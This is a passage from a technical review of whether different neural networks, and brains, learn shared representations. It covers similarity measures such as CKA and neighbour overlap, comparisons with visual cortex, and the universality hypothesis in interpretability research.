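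Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and this may not be the pair with the highest real similarity. If larger models have one layer whose activations spread over unusually many directions, the correction lowers their scores more, even when their best match involves other layers.

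Shi and colleagues tested this on 17 vision networks and several families of language models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. But when they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. The LLaMA-1 result is more an illustration than a measurement because it rests on only three model sizes. It is still enough to reopen the question of global convergence, which Shi and colleagues leave unresolved.

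The neighbour trend is also less secure than it looked, because a few very large activations can determine whether models seem to converge. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing networks. With that step, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family of language models, at the middle layer and after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues left the step out, both trends reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

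### Coarse and fine agreement

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, with those in a language model. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew from 1,024 images to 15 million. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 images but fewer than one in a million of 15 million, so the larger collection sets a much stricter standard for nearness. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable.

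Networks trained on the same medium stayed much more similar. In collections of 1 million and 15 million images, pairs such as DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. On ImageNet pictures, RSA was about 0.95 for vision networks of the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the activations for each class, even the least similar pair of vision networks reached 0.94. So different vision networks arrange classes in very similar ways, but their arrangements of individual pictures are somewhat less similar.

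Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of photographs. They increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images and again kept the number of neighbours at ten. Based on the slopes they report, the overlap typically fell to about 40% of its initial value between vision networks, and to about 9% between vision and language models. It barely changed between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Different training thus seems to affect the fine structure more than a different start does, although the test of random starts included no vision networks.

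The two groups disagree mainly about what this decline means. Shi and colleagues describe it as at least partly a change of scale, since a larger collection requires finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues agree but argue that convergence on a single representation would have to include those finer distinctions. By their stricter definition, the convergence of vision and language has not been established. Vision networks come much closer to meeting it, but at an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, many neighbours still appear in only one of the two networks.

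Two layers can have a high CKA score despite such differences. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of vision and language on ImageNet, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in the score. Guth and Ménard's score for weights also gives more influence to high-variance directions, so it too could be high for two layers that agree only on their leading directions.

### Whether similarity on one set of images holds on another

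All the measures above depend on the images that researchers choose. Two networks could have similar activations for photographs of animals and quite different ones for X-rays. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice matters. For 64 vision networks, each trained on at least as many images as ImageNet contains, they computed the CKA between every pair of networks on each of 23 datasets. They then correlated these CKA values between each pair of datasets.

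A high correlation means that the network pairs most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on the other. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of pairs was fairly consistent across datasets. The scores themselves can still change. If three pairs have a CKA of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1 even though every score is at least 40% lower. In the study, scores varied considerably between datasets, most of all for pairs with moderate similarity.

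The training objective had the largest effect on how well the order of similarities carried over from one dataset to another. Networks trained without labels or captions were the most consistent, and comparisons between classifiers and networks trained on captioned pictures were the least. Architecture and training set size mattered little, although networks trained on less varied pictures gave noticeably different results. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn features tied to their training classes, and that these features are less useful for pictures of other things. Guth and Ménard's networks are all classifiers, the group for which similarity on one dataset is the weakest guide to similarity on another.

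Some datasets agreed with hardly any others, notably two sets of medical images and one of aircraft. ImageNet was also inconsistent, though more mildly, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the other two datasets Guth and Ménard used. This may be partly because their images differ in resolution, a difference they removed by shrinking the ImageNet images.

The study also limits the claim that good networks are alike. On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy had similar activations. On ImageNet, the link between accuracy and similarity was weak, and many pairs of accurate networks had a low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues think that varied photographs offer more ways to recognise an object, for example from its background, so training pushes networks less towards one solution. This conflicts with Huh and colleagues' finding on Places-365. Huh and colleagues measured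 neighbour overlap, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Ciernik and colleagues saw similar trends when they used a version of CKA that emphasises nearby images.

The similarity of activations also varies from image to image within a dataset. Saha and colleagues rotated the activations of 21 supervised vision networks, including several VGGs, into one shared space and tested the alignment on 5,000 new images. Activations were most similar across networks for typical, unambiguous examples of a class and least similar for cluttered or unusual ones. The images with the least similar activations were much the same among CNNs as among transformers, but untrained networks showed a different pattern, so the pattern in trained networks comes from training. Networks will therefore look more alike when compared on clean, centred photographs than on difficult ones.

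### What activations reveal about weights

Huh and colleagues briefly consider whether convergence extends to weights, but their evidence, which includes Git Re-Basin, is limited to networks of the same architecture. They note that the weights of networks with different architectures may not be compatible. The evidence for universality across architectures therefore comes from activations, including Saha and colleagues' shared space and the shared dimensions that Chen and Bonner reported, with almost none from channel weights.

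Similar activations also don't guarantee that weights can be compared after a rotation. In Saha and colleagues' shared space, one network's activations for a picture could be matched to another network's activations for the same picture 64% to 87% of the time, compared with 1 in 5,000 by chance. Yet the average correlation along each axis was only 0.35 to 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 means that one network's values account for about a quarter of the variance in the other's. For VGG-11, the design Guth and Ménard used, the correlation was 0.45. Guth and Ménard's alignments were probably better than this, because fitting 21 networks into one space is harder than aligning two of the same design, and the average counts minor axes as much as major ones. They don't report how good the alignments were for networks trained on different datasets.

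Low similarity between activations is also hard to interpret. In networks without a ReLU, such as Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, an invertible matrix $V$ can change a layer's activations without changing the output. Shi and colleagues tested which of these equivalent solutions training reaches in a linear autoencoder. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, regardless of the amount of training data. With weight decay, pairs reliably reached it with at least 4,096 training examples.

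Guth and Ménard trained without weight decay, so their networks could have differed in this way too, and a rotation can't undo any stretching in $V$. The problem is probably smaller in practice. A ReLU rules out most choices of $V$. Shi and colleagues also trained image networks on 250,000 pictures without weight decay, and all 96 pairs of runs had matching neighbours by their criterion, which they had not expected.

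Ciernik and colleagues' approach could be applied to weights with little extra work. Guth and Ménard's score uses images only to align the two networks, so they could align the same pair separately with CIFAR pictures, ImageNet pictures and medical scans, then compare the scores. If the scores were about the same, the similarity would come from the weights rather than the choice of pictures. If the score were much lower for medical scans, the networks would share an encoding only for everyday photographs.

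## How vision networks compare with the visual cortex

Researchers can compare a network with a brain much as they compare two networks, by showing both the same pictures and comparing their activity. Guth and Ménard cite two well-known results of this kind as background to their work on weights. Later studies found that the activations many networks share are also the ones that most resemble activity in the visual cortex. All of this evidence concerns activity, so it doesn't show whether the connections between a brain's neurons resemble a network's weights.

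### Shared responses and prediction by regression

Visual signals enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, where each neuron responds to edges and stripes in a small part of the scene. Later areas respond to more complex patterns. In monkeys, the inferior temporal (IT) cortex comes near the end of this sequence, and many of its neurons respond to particular kinds of objects across a range of positions and sizes. The ventral temporal cortex has a similar role in humans.

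Scientists can record from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) with electrodes in monkeys, but in humans they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Scientists record the response to a picture as a list of numbers, one per voxel.

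Voxels don't correspond one to one between people, just as channels don't between networks. In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues showed people the same film and rotated each person's responses in ventral temporal cortex into a shared space using the Procrustes method, which Guth and Ménard later used on networks. About 35 dimensions captured what the responses had in common, and a classifier trained on other people's aligned responses could identify which part of the film a new person was watching.

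Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) predicted the response of each recording site in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex as a weighted sum of a network's activations. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted IT responses better, although the researchers had not fitted the networks to any brain data. The best network accounted for nearly half of the variance that any model could have explained.

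Most of the later studies use ridge regression for such predictions. If the matrix $X$ holds the network's activations, with one row per picture, and $y$ holds a neuron's responses, the method finds the weights $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise. For example, suppose a single channel has activations −2, 0 and 2, and the neuron's responses are −3, 0 and 3. The weight is 1.5 without the penalty and 1 with $\lambda = 4$. The researchers then predict the responses to new pictures and correlate the predictions with the real responses. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same picture, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

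Regression is more permissive than the rotation that Guth and Ménard use. A good prediction therefore shows that the network contains the information in the neuron's response, possibly among much else, but not that this information is equally prominent in the network and the brain.

### The dimensions that networks share with people

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Chen and Bonner asked which parts of a network's activations resemble brain activity. They used fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people all saw the same 872 photographs. They split each layer's activations into principal components and gave each component two scores. Universality measures how well other networks' activations predict the component, and brain similarity measures how well people's fMRI responses predict it. Both scores are correlations on held-out pictures.

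They did this for more than 200,000 components from three sets of trained networks. One set had 20 copies of a ResNet-18 with different random starts, another had 19 architectures, and the third had nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. The results were much the same in each set, with most components scoring close to 0 on both measures and a small minority scoring high on both. Hardly any components resembled the brain without also appearing in the other networks.

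This pattern could partly be an artefact, because both scores depend on how easily regression can predict the same component. A component that responds to only a handful of the 872 pictures would score low on both, however much it had in common with the brain. But Chen and Bonner showed with simulated data that the two scores don't have to rise together. Untrained networks also shared components, but these resembled the brain much less than those shared by trained networks. If ease of prediction were the whole explanation, training should have made less difference.

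Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and used RSA to compare the distances between pictures in the reduced network with those in the brain. The trained networks' scores rose slightly. So a handful of shared dimensions can account for a network's whole RSA score, even though the full network has thousands.

In the networks' second-to-last layers, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures by subject, such as food, animals or sports. A map of the pictures based on these dimensions had a correlation of 0.35 with similarities between the pictures' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.03 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks, which mainly reflected broad gradients of brightness.

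Chen and Bonner found universal dimensions at every depth, whereas Guth and Ménard found that channel weights were less similar in deeper layers. Their methods could explain the difference. Chen and Bonner predicted each component from all the sampled layers of another network at once, so a component from a late layer could count as universal even if the other network had it in an early one. Guth and Ménard compared only layers at the same depth.

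In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues developed a method for choosing pictures on which vision networks agree strongly or weakly, and did the same with sentences for language models. Networks matched the brain better on the high-agreement sets than on the low-agreement sets. The researchers conclude that high-performing networks resemble brains because both converge on the same representations.

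Choosing the pictures makes this a more direct test than correlating scores across existing networks, but the pictures differ in more than how much the networks agree on them. Saha and colleagues found that networks agree most on typical, unambiguous examples of a class. Such pictures might also produce clearer or more consistent responses in the brain, and that alone would raise the match. Hosseini and colleagues also examined which features distinguish the two sets, and matching the sets on those features would help separate the explanations.

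### What 162 networks have in common

In the largest study of shared dimensions so far, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They used 22,248 pictures from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, with 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

For each network, they took the activations $z$ in the second-to-last layer and computed the similarity of every pair of pictures,

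$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. They then approximated this matrix as $S \approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has one row per picture, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every picture a loading. For example, a food dimension would have high loadings for pictures of meals and loadings near 0 for everything else. Because every network has the same pictures as its rows, the researchers could compare columns directly, without rotating anything.

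The researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each pair of networks one to one and scored each match by its squared cosine. Like Gröger and colleagues, they shuffled the pictures to correct the score for chance agreement. For example, if a dimension has loadings of (3, 4, 0) on three pictures and its match has (4, 3, 0), the squared cosine is 0.92. With a chance level of 0.2, the corrected score is (0.92 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.90. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 networks.

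Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196 across all the dimensions. For comparison, repeating the calculation for a single network from different starting points gave a typical agreement of 0.84. The most universal dimension reached about 64% of this ceiling, and the average was less than a quarter of it. The repeats all used the same trained network. Retraining the network each time, as Guth and Ménard did for their reference pair, would probably lower the ceiling.

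To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to look at the 64 pictures with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions. Participants saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected the kind of object, either alone or together with a visual property such as colour. Different pictures of the same kind of object also tended to have similar loadings on universal dimensions.

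However, dimensions specific to one network account for as much of its similarity structure as universal ones do. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarity matrix. This decline was almost unrelated to the removed dimension's universality (the correlation was 0.01 across all dimensions).

This is consistent with Chen and Bonner's finding that five or ten universal dimensions are enough to match the brain, because a network can share a few dimensions with the brain and still organise pictures largely in its own way. A high score for brain similarity is therefore little indication of how much of the network a researcher has explained.

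### Does any design choice explain universality?

Mahner and colleagues compared groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect. They conclude that no single design factor accounts for universality.

| What differs | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | Not significant |
| ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | Not significant |
| Type of training without labels | 10 | Higher for contrastive methods, but not significant |
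| Learning from pictures alone, by matching pictures with captions, or both ways | 9 | Lower for matching alone, but not significant |
| Visual task, with the same pictures | 23 | Strong; highest for recognising objects and scenes |

Contrastive methods train a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture and different activations to different pictures. Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy correlated reliably with universality.

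The conclusion is stronger for architecture and size than for the training task. A test with only nine or ten networks can miss large effects, and the estimated effect in the comparison involving captions was large, though not statistically significant. In the only sizeable comparison of tasks, the type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation between networks. The networks with the highest universality in that comparison had learned to recognise objects or scenes, and all of Guth and Ménard's networks were classifiers. The agreement between those classifiers across datasets may therefore not extend to networks trained on other kinds of task.

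The kind of training image may matter too. Both groups examined a family of networks that shared a design and objective but were trained on different images. In a preliminary analysis of four such networks, trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places, Chen and Bonner found a subset of strongly shared dimensions, which were again the most brain-like. Mahner and colleagues compared networks from this family with their main collection and found an average universality of 0.106 for the one trained on ImageNet, 0.086 for places and 0.056 for faces.

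These results are consistent with each other if training on faces still produces some of the common dimensions, but fewer or weaker ones. The face dataset was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a lack of pictures can't explain its low score. Comparing networks trained on faces and on ImageNet is a harder test of universality across datasets than comparing networks trained on two random sets of ImageNet classes, because the image content differs much more. But the test used only a few networks, and it measured activations rather than weights.

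Universality also fell with depth when Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at earlier layers. The average was 0.377 near the input, 0.349 halfway through, 0.243 near the end and 0.196 in the second-to-last layer. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each depth only against the same depth in other networks. Still, Guth and Ménard, who also compared layers at matching depths, found a similar decline in channel weights.

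### Predicting monkey neurons and human judgements

Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict activity in the IT cortex of two macaques that had seen the same pictures. They kept 298 recording sites with reliable responses. Networks with higher average universality predicted this activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used a layer slightly earlier than the second-to-last one.

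Mahner and colleagues found nearly the same relationship for human judgements. In an earlier experiment, people had made about 4.6 million choices, each time picking which of three objects was least like the other two. Mahner and colleagues predicted each choice from the similarities between a network's loadings. Average universality correlated with the accuracy of these predictions at 0.76.

Correlations across networks can be misleading if one unusual group scores low on both measures. For example, networks trained for tasks such as removing noise or estimating depth had low universality and might be poor models of the brain for other reasons. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing the more universal half of each network's dimensions with the less universal half. The more universal half predicted IT activity better. It also predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37%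 for the other half and 33% for guessing.

Another possibility is that brains and networks agree only because both separate objects into familiar categories. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each network's dimensions followed object categories, the correlation with IT prediction barely changed, at 0.76. For human judgements, it fell to 0.58. The adjustment uses one average per network, so it doesn't remove category structure from the dimensions themselves. Mahner and colleagues also had only 12 pictures per category, too few to measure universality reliably within a category.

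They also studied nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements. The extra training raised universality in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, and improved the prediction of IT activity. This suggests that learning to match people's judgements also makes a network more like other networks, which a correlation between existing networks could not show.

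The average correlation between predicted and actual IT responses was still only 0.355 for trained networks, well below the median noise ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for the two monkeys. Part of the shortfall probably comes from reducing each network to 50 dimensions, since Yamins and colleagues used many more features.

### What untrained networks share

Some of the agreement between networks might come from the pictures rather than from learning. Mahner and colleagues tested this with random noise, the pictures' raw pixels, and untrained versions of 79 architectures.

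| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Picture pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks had little in common with trained ones, but they agreed with each other about as well as trained networks did. A high universality score therefore does not by itself show that networks have learned the same thing. The evidence for learning is that training replaces one set of common dimensions with another that resembles the brain more. Among untrained networks, universality had almost no correlation with IT prediction (0.06). Its correlation with the prediction of human judgements was 0.67, although these predictions were only slightly better than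 guessing.

Untrained networks can have similar activations because they all respond to the same pictures. Their weights are independent random numbers, so Guth and Ménard's shrinkage leaves almost nothing to compare. Agreement between weight directions after shrinkage is therefore better evidence of shared learning than agreement between activations, provided that the correction for chance works as intended.

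### Power laws in mouse and human V1

*Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) compares the eigenvalues of V1 responses to natural images in seven mice and eight people. The mouse data are calcium imaging recordings of individual neurons, which glow more brightly when active. The human data are fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

Random variation between viewings would distort the eigenvalues, so Gauthaman and colleagues used two presentations of each picture. They found directions in which the two sets of responses varied together, then measured how much of this shared variance remained for new pictures. In both species, the variance followed a power law,

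$$\text{variance} \propto \text{rank}^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was −1.19 in mice and −1.85 in people, so the variance falls by a factor of about 15 in mice and 71 in people between the 10th and the 100th direction. These values contradict earlier suggestions that visual systems share one ideal exponent, close to −1.

The two species looked much more alike when the researchers compared variance against spatial scale instead of rank. Each direction is a pattern of activity across the cortex, and its scale is roughly the size of the patches in which neighbouring neurons or voxels are active together. In both species, variance followed a power law in scale, with reported exponents of −5.27 in mice and −5.36 in people. The minus signs seem to be a convention, since variance increases with patch size. Halving the scale reduces the variance about 40-fold in either species.

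The match between these numbers is less exact than it appears, because the mouse exponent has a standard deviation of 1.14. It is still notable because one method records single neurons and the other records voxels.

The finding doesn't bear directly on Guth and Ménard's claim, because two visual systems can divide their variance in the same way but respond to different features. Spatial scale also has no obvious counterpart in a network's channels, because the order of channels in a convolutional layer is arbitrary, whereas neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to be active together.

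### Comparisons with V1 depend on the analysis

Comparisons with early visual cortex can be fragile, as a claim by Leutenegger (2026) shows. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compared a small CNN with fMRI responses from three people who had seen 720 object pictures. Using representational similarity analysis (RSA), it found that the untrained network matched V1 better than the same network after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (0.053 versus 0.022). Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes a network's early layers less like the brain.

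The untrained network's advantage disappeared when Leutenegger showed the networks pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in training, instead of 224 by 224. A single brightness value for each picture also scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network. In a later revision note, he warns that the V1 result depends on the choice of analysis. When he standardised the network's channels, the difference changed from +0.030 in favour of the untrained network to −0.011, but the untrained network kept its advantage when he used Euclidean distances between responses instead of correlations.

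Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traces the original result to the fact that some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the picture, which can hide how the responses change from one picture to the next. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One picture changes these to 11, 18 and 31, and another changes them to 9, 22 and 29. The two patterns have a correlation of 0.94, so they look almost identical. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which have a correlation of −1.

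Removing the average profile from the scans reduced the untrained network's advantage from +0.030 to +0.005. Leutenegger predicted that the same advantage would appear in the Natural Scenes Dataset if he left the profile in, and it appeared in all eight people. With that dataset's standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Ridge regression favoured the trained network in both datasets.

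Leutenegger recommends centring or normalising the responses within each scanning session. Chen and Bonner had done this, so their results don't have this problem. But Leutenegger also found that a simple model of local brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than every network he tested. A network can therefore resemble V1 to some extent just by tracking brightness and contrast.

### From activity to connections

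These studies would support a shared encoding in brains and networks only if similar activity implied similar connections. For two layers in artificial networks, matching inputs and outputs strongly constrain the weight covariance. The same argument doesn't work for brain data, because researchers rarely record all the inputs to the neurons they study, and neurons within an area also influence each other. Regression can also stretch one system's activity to fit the other's, and a voxel averages the activity of neurons with different connections.

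The nearest evidence on individual neurons concerns their receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that drives it most strongly, which researchers can estimate from its responses to many images. Biraj Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, treated receptive fields as random draws from a Gaussian distribution, much as the rainbow model treats a layer's neurons. For V1, they used the covariance

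$$C(p,q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2f^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-c\rVert^2+\lVert q-c\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are two positions in the image and $c$ is the centre of the field. The first factor makes nearby positions vary together, and the second makes the field fade away from its centre. The constants $f$ and $s$ set how fine the pattern is and how large the field is.

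The leading eigenvectors of this covariance resemble those of receptive fields recorded in V1. Trockman and colleagues' formula for the filters of trained CNNs has similar components, so V1 and artificial networks seem to have similar spatial statistics. But smoothness and symmetry could explain most of this similarity, as they could for the similarity between the filters of different CNNs. The comparison also leaves out how neurons in later areas combine many different inputs, which would be the counterpart of Guth and Ménard's channel weights.

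A receptive field combines the effects of the eye, the pathway to the cortex and the connections within V1, so circuits with different synapses could produce the same field.

The MICrONS project, which published its main results in *Nature* in 2025, has produced data much closer to what a direct test would need. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

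None of the brain comparisons described above uses these data. The closest work from the project is *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, by Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025). They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. Artificial recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task developed a similar rule. The study compares which pairs of neurons connect in brains and networks, but it doesn't test whether the weights vary along the same directions.

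To apply Guth and Ménard's method, researchers would choose a group of neurons as inputs and another as outputs, and use the size of each synapse as an estimate of its strength. They would align the input neurons' activity with a network layer's activations for the same videos, rotate the synaptic covariance to match, and compare the leading directions. There are several obstacles:

- Many inputs come from outside the reconstructed tissue, and many of the reconstructed axons are incomplete.
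- Most pairs of neurons have no synapse, and a neuron's outgoing synapses are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. The weights therefore don't scatter around zero as they do in an untrained CNN, so the correction for chance would need a different starting model.
- With a single mouse, there is no second animal to provide a ceiling like the one from two networks trained on the same pictures.

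As with artificial networks, finding similar synaptic covariances in two animals could reflect only the similarity of their neural activity. If the strength of each connection depended only on how similarly the two neurons respond, animals with similar activity would automatically have similar synaptic covariances. Real wiring follows this rule only loosely, so researchers could remove the part of the wiring that activity predicts and check whether the synaptic directions still agree.

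## What shared weight statistics would mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network reaches its answers, often by working out what its neurons respond to and what its weights do with those responses. The work is slow, and researchers usually have to start again with each new network. If separately trained networks develop the same internal parts, an explanation found in one would also apply to the others. Guth and Ménard's results are relevant here, but they describe networks at a coarser level than most explanations need.

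### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted sum of neurons, which is often just a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

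Curve detectors, for example, can be explained at this level. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid, with the positive weights arranged along the curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the later neuron. Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand in this pattern and obtained neurons that behaved much like the learned ones.

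"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and a couple of low-level features that recur in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. It calls this evidence anecdotal. A proper test would have to distinguish matching features from different ones that respond to many of the same pictures, as detectors of fur texture and dog bodies do. It would then have to find the same structure in the weights between matching features, over several layers and in many networks.

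Whether different networks learn the same features affects what kind of interpretability research makes sense. Olah and colleagues draw a comparison with cell biology, which would have few general lessons if every species had its own set of organelles. If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue features once, in a "periodic table of visual features". If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever those models change.

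### Neurons, features, circuits and subspaces

Networks can have several kinds of structure in common, and some are much more useful for interpretability than others.

| What recurs | What two networks would share |
|---|---|
| Neurons | Single neurons that respond to the same thing, such as a curve at one orientation |
| Features | Directions with the same meaning, even if one network spreads them over many neurons |
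| Circuits | The same features, connected by weights with the same structure |
| Subspaces | The same set of directions along which a layer's weights vary most |

Guth and Ménard's evidence on channels concerns only subspaces. They write that channel eigenvectors "cannot be easily visualized and interpreted", and did not try to describe them one by one. Two networks may therefore share a direction without anyone knowing whether it represents curves, fur or nothing a person could name. The spatial eigenvectors are easy to visualize, but they don't record which two channels each pattern connects, and describing a circuit requires that information.

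Two layers can differ a great deal within a shared subspace. Suppose a layer has two input channels, one for curves and one for fur, and its neurons have the weights $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$ in equal numbers. The variance on each channel is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and the covariance between the channels is 0. A second layer, whose neurons are random draws from a standard Gaussian, has the same covariance matrix, the identity. If both layers started from much smaller weights, so that nearly all of this variance comes from training, the Bures-Wasserstein cosine between them is 1, apart from sampling noise.

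Every neuron in the first layer responds to either curves or fur, while almost every neuron in the second responds to a mixture, so only the first layer has two distinct features. This difference can't be seen in the eigenvectors, because any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of the identity matrix.

Suppose one picture activates only the curve channel and another only the fur channel. After a ReLU, no neuron in the first layer responds to both pictures, but about a quarter of those in the second layer do. The rainbow model treats neurons as random draws, like those in the second layer, so if that model is right, looking for the meaning of a single neuron would be the wrong approach.

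### One algorithm, different parts

The clearest tests at finer levels come from small networks whose algorithm researchers can work out completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as adding hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and scores every possible answer $c$.

To add numbers on a clock with $n$ hours, the networks turn each number into a rotation. They combine the two rotations and give each answer a score proportional to

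$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The numbers 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees, which add up to 420, or 60 after a full turn, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. With $k = 5$, each hour is a turn of 150 degrees. Now 9 and 5 become 270 and 30 degrees, and their sum of 300 degrees is again 2 o'clock.

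A network can use either value of $k$, or several at once. For groups other than clocks, the algorithm uses matrices instead of rotations, and there are again several sets a network can use. Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups and two architectures, with four random starts for each combination, and found this algorithm every time.

The choice of matrices varied across 50 networks that the researchers trained on the 120 ways of reordering five objects, even though the networks differed only in their random start. Most often a network used two sets of matrices, but some used more. The two most common sets were a single number that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a set of 4 by 4 matrices with a different matrix for each reordering. Networks did not simply prefer the smallest matrices, which the researchers had expected them to do.

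In the most closely studied network, 119 of the 128 neurons worked only with the 4 by 4 matrices, 7 worked only with the even-or-odd number, and 2 never responded. Removing the product of the 4 by 4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, so the network depended on that product.

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality, which means that networks follow common principles but carry them out with somewhat arbitrary parts. In their view, it does not support strong universality, which would require similar training to always produce the same features and circuits. An explanation of one network therefore gives researchers a list of possible parts, and they have to check which of them the next network uses. This check can be quick, since Chughtai and colleagues could identify the matrices by correlating a network's scores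 with the formula for each set, without looking at its weights.

Comparing weight covariances would miss this kind of universality. In a clock network with $k = 1$, the first-layer weights follow waves that complete one cycle over the twelve inputs. With $k = 5$, the waves complete five cycles. The two sets of waves are perpendicular, so the weight covariances have no direction in common and their cosine is 0, even though both networks use the same algorithm. Networks therefore don't need a shared subspace to share an algorithm, and the example of curves and fur shows that a shared subspace doesn't guarantee shared features.

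*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common principle more abstractly. The researchers had expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. On a 6-hour clock, for example, the remainders after dividing by 2 and by 3 identify the hour. But in many networks, only one of the values of $k$ used corresponded to an exact split of this kind. The researchers therefore proposed an approximate version of the theorem, which covers several earlier explanations and extends to reorderings. This version is more universal but gives less information about the weights of any particular network.

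### Matching neurons and feature dictionaries

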